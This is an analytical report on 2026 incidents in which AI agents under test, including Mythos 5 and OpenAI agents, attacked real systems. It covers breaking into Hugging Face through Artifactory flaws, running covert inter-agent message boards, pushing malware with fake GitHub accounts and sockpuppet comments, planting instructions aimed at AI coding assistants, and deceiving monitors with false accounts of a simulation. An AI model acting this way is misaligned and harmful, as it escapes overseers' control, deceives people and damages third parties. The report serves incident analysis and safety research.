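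The researchers also paused the recording at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had settled on the package plan, up to 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and to near zero by the time the model published the package, although nothing in the evidence justified its growing confidence.

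In the replays, adding evidence at action 67 that the target was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox (the closed environment it was supposed to stay in) remained around 45 percent. When a tool output explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went on to upload the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

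In another set of replays, the researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied the number of turns between this message and the point where the model had originally acted.

| Scope reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Last thing in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
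| Three turns earlier | 40% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. A few turns of the model's own activity were enough to override an instruction it would otherwise have followed. This weakens Anthropic's July claim that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The replays do not test that claim directly, because they start with the model already far along. But in simulated exercises that Anthropic built later, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 still caused severe harm in most runs. Leaving out the scope statement was poor practice, but it may not have been a but-for cause of what Mythos 5 did.

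None of the replays that Anthropic describes gave Mythos 5 a truthful prompt from the beginning, so they don't show how much the false sentence about internet access contributed at the start of the run, before the model had a plan to defend.

### Opus 4.7 and the research model failed differently

When asked during its attack on the company with the clashing name, Opus 4.7 said in 89 percent of answers that the company was real, and in 75 percent that it was authorised to access the system. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a live production system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one.

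As those answers suggest, stronger evidence that the site was real made little difference. Opus 4.7 acted on the real site in about 69 percent of unedited replays, and in 67 percent after the researchers inserted a registration record for a years-old business. A banner on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading rather than scanning or changing anything. A direct note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 would usually have obeyed a prohibition if it had met one, but its reasoning included the question of whether it had permission in only 1.5 percent of replays.

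The internal research model had seemed the best behaved because it stopped when it recognised a real company. The replays suggest this was partly luck. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. It never backed off when the real company name was replaced with a fictional one, and it always did when the researchers added a sentence to its reasoning asserting that the target was real.

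Even with a low chance of stopping at any one moment, the model might eventually have stopped. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping every ten actions, it would more likely than not have stopped within about 130 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the decisions are independent or correlated, and notes that if they are correlated, the model might never have stopped.

Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task with a command, without penalty, if the environment had broken. In every replay, the model then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down. A working exit in the harness would probably have prevented this intrusion, despite the model's biased reading of the evidence.

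### What safeguards and monitors would have caught

Anthropic also ran its safeguards on the recordings of the three main incidents. The classifiers on its public models would have blocked all three, but they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. The tests could not have run with those classifiers on, so their absence is weak evidence of carelessness.

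A monitor that allows hacking inside the exercise but stops it outside is a fairer comparison. Anthropic has since built live monitors for sandbox escapes and reports that they catch them reliably. Older tools did less well. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each proposed action before it runs, would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's.

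An offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The model's false story about a simulation had misled the monitor as well. Anyone who blames the harm on missing supervision therefore has to say what kind was missing, because a person or program that trusted Mythos 5's explanations might have let it continue.

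### Whether another model would have behaved better

To find out how much depended on this particular model, Anthropic replayed the same recordings with other Claude models. When replayed from the point where it committed to its package plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23 percent of the time. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, held back about 85 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 always did. On the research model's recording, however, Opus 5 went ahead almost every time, as the research model did.

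These swaps are artificial because the new model continues from actions it did not choose, and Anthropic sampled only one turn. Anthropic therefore also built complete simulations, each with a misconfigured capture-the-flag task and a fake internet. A run counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82 percent, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

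The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a larger gap. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute ran models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 made such attempts in 60 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent, but its figure is hard to interpret because in most runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

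### The probability of necessity

We can use such rates to estimate how likely it is that, when a factor was present and harm occurred, the harm would not have occurred without that factor. The computer scientist Judea Pearl called this the probability of necessity, which is the but-for test expressed as a probability. If p1 is the rate of harm with the factor and p0 the rate without it, then under certain assumptions the probability of necessity equals (p1 − p0)/p1.

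Anthropic does not calculate the probability of necessity, but its results are enough for a rough example. In this example, 80 of 100 runs end in severe harm with Mythos 5, and 30 of the same 100 do with a successor such as Opus 5. If those 30 are all among the 80, they end in severe harm with either model, and the other 50 do so only with Mythos 5. The probability of necessity is then 50/80, or 0.625.

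The formula assumes that the two sets of runs differ only in the model, and that Opus 5 never does harm in a run where Mythos 5 would have behaved. Without the second assumption, up to 20 of Opus 5's 30 harmful runs could fall among the 20 that were harmless with Mythos 5. Then only 10 of Mythos 5's 80 harmful runs would also have been harmful with Opus 5, and the figure rises to 70/80, or 0.875. The formula therefore gives the low end of a range. Applying the result to the real incident also assumes that rates from a simulation hold there, which is by far the weakest assumption.

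The same formula works for other factors:

| What is corrected | p1 | p0 | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 replaced by Opus 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.625 |
| Scope reminder just before the harmful act | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Scope reminder three turns earlier | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Network sealed | Any rate above 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first row comes from complete simulations and the reminder rows from replays of the incident, so their p1 values differ. The last row needs no experiment, because a model that cannot reach the internet cannot attack a stranger over it. This assumes that the environment stays sealed, and OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment that summer.

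The figures for the model, the lack of a timely reminder and the network add up to 2.525, so they cannot be shares of blame, which would have to add up to 1. The total exceeds 1 because a single harmful run can need all three factors and then counts towards each of them. Dividing each figure by 2.525 would give roughly 25 percent for the model, 36 percent for the missing reminder and 40 percent for the network, but these percentages would be meaningless. Including another necessary condition, such as PyPI's acceptance of a disposable email address, would lower all of them even though nobody had behaved any better. Percentages of responsibility, like those in the Tesla Autopilot verdict, require a judgment about fault.

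The Opus 4.7 replays illustrate the difference between necessity and fault. The banner forbidding access cut the share of replays with more aggressive actions (writing, scanning and trying to bypass logins) from 20.8 percent to 2.1 percent, so the missing banner has a probability of necessity of about 0.9. But the banner would have been on the victim's own website, and it would be absurd to blame a company mainly for not posting one to keep out somebody else's test.

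### The comparison a court would need

A figure of 0.625 is above the one-half that a civil claimant has to reach, so a victim might be able to prove that Mythos 5's disposition made the difference. The figure depends heavily on the comparison, though. It is 0.73 with Opus 4.7 as the substitute, which did severe harm in 22 percent of Anthropic's simulated runs, and 0.98 with AISI's rates for Mythos 5 and Opus 5. On the research model's recording, replacing that model with Opus 5 gives roughly zero.

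None of these substitutes is quite the right one, either. The exercise was meant to measure Mythos 5, so using a different model would have defeated its purpose. A careful developer would more naturally have supplied Mythos 5 itself with better training.

Anthropic's assessment comes close to describing such a model. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few exercises that gave a model an impossible task and rewarded it for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose that version. It now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake that likely helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

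A follow-up experiment supports this. Anthropic took a checkpoint from halfway through reinforcement learning (training by reward) and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

This is probably the most useful part of the assessment for a claimant, because it identifies a particular decision, an available alternative and a plausible link to the harm. It still falls short of proof, partly because the two original versions differed in another way: the chosen one had been penalised for asking unnecessary questions. The follow-up also used more exercises than Anthropic had at the time. Finally, Anthropic does not report how often either alternative would take severely harmful actions, so the formula has no value for p0.

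Whether the choice was careless is a separate question, and Anthropic has a reasonable defence. The test results gave only a faint warning, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. A claimant would answer that the company was about to run this model in hacking tests without safeguards, where a small regression in alignment called for more caution than it would in an office assistant.

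### How far to trust the replays

Replays, like other reconstructions, are limited because researchers have to invent what would have happened next. Tool outputs written by a language model may contain clues that the real internet would not. Each replay also starts mid-run, with the model's earlier misconduct already in the context, so some of the later misconduct may simply continue it.

The complete simulations avoid the second problem but have others. Anthropic's automated auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, so rates of bad behaviour are likely to be higher than in a fixed environment. In every severely harmful run, the model had also written that something about the situation was fake. This was true, so it is hard to tell biased reasoning from a correct guess.

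Anthropic relied on machine graders throughout and could not check all of their output by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, but the probability of necessity also depends on the absolute rates. If the grader wrongly added ten percentage points to both models' scores, the true rates would be 0.7 and 0.2, and the probability of necessity would be 0.71 instead of 0.625.

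An error in the other direction may matter more. Models generally behave better when they suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at spotting the test. If they were better at spotting the test, p0 is too low and the figure for swapping models is too high.

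Anthropic was also judging its own model and had reasons to be lenient. But it judged Mythos 5 more harshly in September than in July, and it published the transcript of that run so that others could check the analysis. The worst behaviour did turn out to belong to a model Anthropic has already superseded, which is more comfortable for the company.

AISI's work on a separate incident, from its own tests, provides a partial check. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that a long-running agent receives when its context fills up, adding up to 16 clarifications that the person under attack was real and had no connection with the exercise. With about four, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged when asked that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every sample. This matches Anthropic's finding that evidence affected what Mythos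 5 wrote more than what it did. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples. The three remaining attacks also fit the momentum effect, since an instruction within a long summary may influence the model less than a message it has just read. AISI shared findings with Anthropic during the work, so the two investigations were not wholly separate, though each organisation published its own analysis.

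METR is supposed to provide a more independent view. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks that the parties can extend. News searches in the autumn of 2026 found no METR report on the incidents. In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but this is a separate and much more limited piece of work. It is based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

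### Finding the faulty step automatically

Anthropic's team studied a handful of transcripts in depth, which would be impractical for every agent failure. Other researchers have tried to automate part of this work. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of annotated failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents divide up a task. It tests whether a method can identify from a log which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive error.

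The benchmark defines that error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is a but-for test with a tiebreaker. When several mistakes were each necessary for the failure, the earliest gets the blame only because it came first. The best method in the original paper identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent. Those scores date from 2025, and the underlying models have improved greatly since.

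*ASCon* (2026) interprets agents and their steps in relation to each other. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a benchmark for analyzing failures from more than one perspective, which seems to suit incidents with many causes better. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists another new benchmark and a method that converts flat logs into causal graphs. Because several benchmarks are in use, no single score is the best result of 2026.

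A tool with a perfect score on Who&When would not settle who was to blame in a case like the Irregular incidents. The benchmark covers failed tasks rather than harm to third parties, and only the agents in the log can be blamed for their steps. This leaves out causes such as an open gateway, a false sentence in a prompt, or a decision made in training months earlier. An investigator could still use such a tool to choose which of Mythos 5's 1,881 actions to replay first.

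## OpenAI's agents and the intrusion into Hugging Face

In the Irregular tests, the models found a route to the internet that somebody had left open. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had no such route, so they made one and used it to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the models, built the test environment, run the test and chosen the agents' permissions, so it was the developer, evaluator and operator. OpenAI could not blame a contractor, though mistakes by several outsiders helped the agents.

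The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents ran in sandboxes without a direct internet connection. They installed software through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy, which large numbers of agents shared.

### Warnings from May to early July

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, traces the trouble to training runs in the spring. On May 8, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them from the internet. The attempt failed but left a stray file in the store. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem deliberately left a note there to ask whether any other agent had the file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By mid-May, agents were using the store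 as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

By May 26, agents were exploiting a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. At about that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe any response.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw to give themselves administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

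Late on July 4, the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. Responders investigated on July 5, found that intruders had administrator-level control, and took the service offline. Over two days they rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs, and blocked the flaws they knew about. The hacking evaluations resumed on July 7.

### The intrusion and its discovery

Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8. That day they set up a new message board, and on July 9 one of them got past the controls on outgoing traffic by exploiting another, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

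The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material about their tasks. On July 10, one found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset there and posted them to the board. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset built to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and about eleven and a half hours later they were running commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one compromised server process to administrator-level access across several computing clusters. They ran code on 41 server processes in total and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

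When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attackers had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, agents breaking into OpenAI's own cloud systems set off an alert. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same attack.

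### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to its premises, where they spent six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. Roughly 1,200 agents used that board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. We can't tell from these shares which model was more likely to take part without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

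The board began with an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

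In the first public explanation, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had targeted Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most agents therefore had both motives, but METR considers their interest in the scorer more important.

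METR found strong evidence that the agents knew Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the exercise, whereas Anthropic's models had repeatedly written that the real systems they attacked were simulated. It is therefore hard to argue that OpenAI's agents made an honest mistake, though this could at least be argued for Anthropic's models.

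Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. Even so, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents established on the board before the attack joined it. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none of them tried.

The investigation had significant limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact non-public information, and the investigators could not run the main model. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI responded. The history of the missed warnings therefore relies on OpenAI's own account, which is easier to believe because it is damaging to OpenAI.

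METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and worried that this made the agents look better than they were. If so, the finding that the agents knew they were overstepping is still fairly reliable, but the finding that they seldom tried to deceive humans is less so. The transcripts are not perfectly reliable either, because at least 96 of them contain tool results that the agents had faked, although every fake METR saw was a small and obvious test.

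### Which contributions were faults

The table gives a provisional judgment on each contributor, based on what OpenAI, METR and the other companies have published. "Condition" here means something that contributed to the harm, whether or not anyone was careless.

| Contributor | Who controlled it | Fault or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training that rewarded persistence | OpenAI | Condition; rewarding break-ins was arguably a fault |
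| Impossible tasks | Benchmark's creators; OpenAI chose to use it | Condition; giving agents no way out was arguably a fault |
| Credentials shared between agents | OpenAI | Fault |
| Unknown flaws in Artifactory | JFrog | Condition, unless JFrog was careless |
| Safeguards off | OpenAI | Condition, but one that called for stronger containment |
| Slow response to warnings | OpenAI | The clearest fault |
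| Credentials exposed online | Users of Hugging Face and other services | Probably faults, but minor ones |
| Exposed endpoint | A customer of Modal, a cloud company | Probably a fault, with an uncertain effect |
| Flaws in Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face | Condition, possibly comparative fault |

Developers can legitimately train agents to be persistent, since customers want agents that finish long jobs, but OpenAI's training also rewarded agents for going beyond their permitted limits. One agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own outputs with those of a hidden original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the research model's training runs. Whether OpenAI was careless to miss this depends on what it could practically have checked at the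 time. It was already monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had paid less attention to training and evaluation runs.

Impossible tasks clearly contributed to the incident. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A benchmark's creators cannot always tell whether a flaw is exploitable, so the flawed tasks don't prove that they were careless. But this benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI could have given its agents a way to report that and stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the incident. A working exit also made a large difference in Anthropic's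 replays.

The causal role of the shared credential is easy to overstate. It let agents write to the first message board and helped them gain administrator rights in June, but OpenAI had removed it from new runs before the July intrusion. The credential may still have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI trained the research model while the first board was in use, and the model's agents rebuilt a board within a day of the evaluations resuming.

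OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests because they would have blocked ExploitGym. It also ran the agents with a generic prompt instead of the harness and prompt from its commercial coding product, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, models compromised outside infrastructure less than 1 percent as often with the production harness and prompt. By the formula for the probability of necessity, the omission of the two scores above 0.99. Leaving them out is harder to defend than switching off the classifiers, because telling an agent not to attack outsiders need not stop it from attacking its target. However, the production harness might have made the test less realistic in other ways, and the agents in the incident ignored an instruction to use only the intended flaw.

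### What the suppliers, bystanders and victim contributed

JFrog sold Artifactory, the product whose flaws the agents exploited, but that alone does not make JFrog negligent, because careful software companies also ship flaws they don't know about. OpenAI ran and configured its own copy. As METR understands it, Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so OpenAI was relying on it for isolation that JFrog may never have promised.

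The people who left working credentials on public websites were careless with their own accounts, and arguably with Hugging Face too. But Hugging Face would have trouble holding them liable for much, because leaked credentials commonly lead to misuse of one account. The agents combined these credentials with flaws in the servers to take over parts of the whole platform.

The agents also took over a program that a customer was running on Modal's cloud and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief said in a statement, reported in Axios' *Scoop*, that the customer had left an endpoint exposed, which let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes. A source told Axios that the program belonged to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. Modal said its own platform was never compromised, and OpenAI agrees. The exposed endpoint made the attack easier, but the agents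 already had internet access through Artifactory, so it is unclear whether the endpoint was a but-for cause.

Hugging Face's flaws were more clearly necessary to the intrusion, because the agents could not have taken over its servers if those servers had handled the malicious dataset safely. A platform that accepts files from strangers should expect some to be malicious, and a court might reduce the damages Hugging Face could recover if the company had protected its servers poorly. Hugging Face limited its own loss by detecting the intrusion and cutting off the agents days before OpenAI knew about it.

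### A failure of security or a failure of alignment

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the incident can be explained without a theory of rogue machines. In her account, OpenAI disabled its safeguards and built poor containment, as "ordinary firms that cut corners" do, and then described its failure in a way that advertised its models' capabilities. She quotes the security expert Dan Guido, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

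Klonick wrote in July, and much of what emerged in August strengthens her case. OpenAI gave its agents a shared store and a shared credential, saw them take the store over, and restarted the tests two days after shutting it down. A company measuring how well a model breaks into computers should expect it to try, whatever its disposition. On this view, the models' behaviour was a known hazard of the work, and OpenAI handled it badly. Only Klonick's claim that someone "left the door open" now looks weaker, because the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Even so, OpenAI now concludes that no single control should be assumed fully robust, and an unknown flaw in one product is a weak excuse when so much depended on that product.

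The case for a failure of alignment begins in May, when an agent filling in a spreadsheet became the first to attack Artifactory, which nobody had asked it to do. Training then rewarded similar conduct and made it more common. In July, agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope and attacked it anyway. When OpenAI blocked one route to the internet, the agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming. A perfectly sealed network would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have changed the model's tendency to attack. OpenAI accepts that the behaviour was misaligned and attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but "rare" is hard to reconcile with months of similar behaviour in training.

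Both accounts are right about causation, because the harm required both the weak containment and the models' disposition. In the Irregular cases, choosing between them shifts much of the blame from one company to another, but here OpenAI was responsible for both the network and the training. A claimant could argue both and would probably find the security failure easier to prove, since courts have long experience with organisations that ignored alarms. To prove careless training, the claimant would have to show what a careful developer would have done, in a field with few settled practices.

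### Why the warnings matter as notice

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In negligence law, such signs can give a defendant notice, meaning that the defendant knew of a danger or had enough information that a careful person would have discovered it. Notice matters mainly for deciding whether the defendant breached its duty of care, because the law requires more care when the foreseeable harm is more likely or more serious. In many American states, knowingly disregarding a serious danger can also expose a defendant to punitive damages. The warnings are therefore likely to be important evidence in the lawsuit over the incident.

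OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how significant the communication between agents was. This may explain the decision to resume, but it is a weak legal defence. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, and responders had identified the message board on June 27. Failing to pass that information up to the leaders would be part of the carelessness.

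OpenAI's better answer is that it fixed the flaws it knew about and the agents escaped through a different one. But the danger was that agents would attack an internal service to get out, whichever flaw they used. By July 5, various OpenAI employees had seen agents reach the internet without permission, communicate in secret and take control of that service. A defendant can ordinarily be liable for a foreseeable harm even if it did not foresee exactly how the harm would happen.

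A warning does not by itself prove that OpenAI's failure to act on it caused the intrusion. If staff had stopped the run on June 27, they might have prevented the outage of July 4, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on or after July 7. The link from the June decision to the intrusion is therefore uncertain and depends on whether stopping the run would have led to a proper investigation. The decision to resume tests on July 7 is much more clearly a but-for cause, because OpenAI would probably have avoided the intrusion if it had kept those tests paused until it understood what the agents had been doing. The late discovery on July 19 and 20 did not contribute to the intrusion, because Hugging Face had already ended it.

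OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This helps a claimant because it suggests that a feasible precaution existed. But an alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 the responders received an alert and let the run continue.

### The Medicare portal

On June 19, a week before agents took over Artifactory, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

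The portal had a flaw that let the agent send instructions to the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

The breach required both the flaw and the agent's conduct. Services Australia or its supplier was responsible for the flaw, which may or may not have resulted from carelessness. The agent's conduct is harder to excuse than similar conduct in a hacking test, because research into medical spending gives no reason to break into anything. This supports the view that the disposition behind the Hugging Face attack extended beyond hacking exercises.

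OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the breach cannot be used to show what OpenAI actually knew in July. A claimant could argue only that better monitoring would have revealed it sooner. OpenAI did not notify Services Australia until September 10, about four weeks later, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15, 88 days after the breach.

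OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged it should have told the government sooner. The breach also led the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to carry out its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which covers reporting obligations and criminal offences.

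The delay left Services Australia unaware of a flaw that other attackers could have used, though it did not cause the June breach. If another attacker had used the flaw after August 12, OpenAI's silence might have been a but-for cause of that second breach. Liability would be less certain, because OpenAI had discovered the flaw but not created it, and a court would first have to decide that OpenAI owed the agency a warning.

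## The UK AI Security Institute's test: internet access given on purpose

In July 2026, agents attacked strangers during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI itself had connected the agents to the internet, so they didn't need a misconfigured network or an unknown software flaw to reach their targets. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with a new one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all.

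UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the two choices, both standard practice at AISI, that made the attacks possible. AISI gave the agents open internet access, which a skilled human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as in the Irregular tests. On the morning of July 28, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, then reviewed all the runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions, the earliest from July 25.

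| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

### The attack on an open-source project

Most of the 19 actions came from one long run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then concluded that its target obtained software from GitHub, the code-hosting platform, and searched there for related projects. It chose one called myNetwork, which had nothing to do with the test. It got around GitHub's sign-up checks, created an account and proposed a code change containing hidden malware.

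An outsider, identified by SC Media as Sinan Can Demir, aged 24, warned the project's maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, then used a second fake account to support its denial. The model planned to delay the second comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a diagram from AISI's technical report described by Willison (2026). The agent also emailed two maintainers under invented names and planted instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages.

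The maintainer never accepted the change, and AISI has found no real-world harm. But the attack briefly gave the agent access to an isolated environment where a suspicious outsider had opened the malicious code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, describes the agent as "developed by a British government lab". This conflates the developer with the evaluator, and their responsibilities differ. Anthropic trained the model and allowed a trusted partner to run it without classifiers, while AISI chose the network, the prompt and the level of supervision.

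### The causes that AISI identified

AISI lists the agent's persistence first. The agent kept looking for other ways to solve the challenge when the intended routes failed. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

AISI also mistakenly made some challenges harder. In some runs, the prompt prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution, which made it falsely appear that the agent could not succeed without breaking the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these flawed instructions. Those 7 runs are counted separately from the 9 in the table.

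In some runs, agents went beyond their task even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly, so the flawed prompts were not a but-for cause in those runs. This is the most damaging finding for Anthropic, which could otherwise argue that AISI had set its model an impossible problem. However, a solvable task may still be too hard for a particular model, and repeated failure could push an agent towards the same behaviour.

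The third cause was open internet access without live monitoring. AISI had granted the access so that agents could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. AISI detected the attack only afterwards, when its general security monitoring picked up the Tor traffic.

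Finally, AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training. Its later "DO NOT ATTACK" replays suggest an explicit ban would have helped, though they did not test one in the original prompt.

A claimant's lawyer could use much of this account. AISI writes that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew of a practical precaution and had the skill to apply it. The lawyer could also point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, four days before the first of AISI's 19 actions. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. AISI can reply that it had never seen a model deceive real people so persistently, and that four days is a short time to rewrite a testing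 protocol. However, it could have paused one evaluation without rewriting the protocol.

### What the difference between models shows

AISI tested several models on the same two ranges with the same internet access, so their behavior can be compared in a way that the Irregular incidents did not allow. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one (3 percent). If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten bad runs less than 2 percent of the time.

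That calculation treats the runs as independent and equally difficult, which is doubtful. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Misconduct in one run could therefore make misconduct easier in later runs. The flawed prompts may also have affected one model more than the other.

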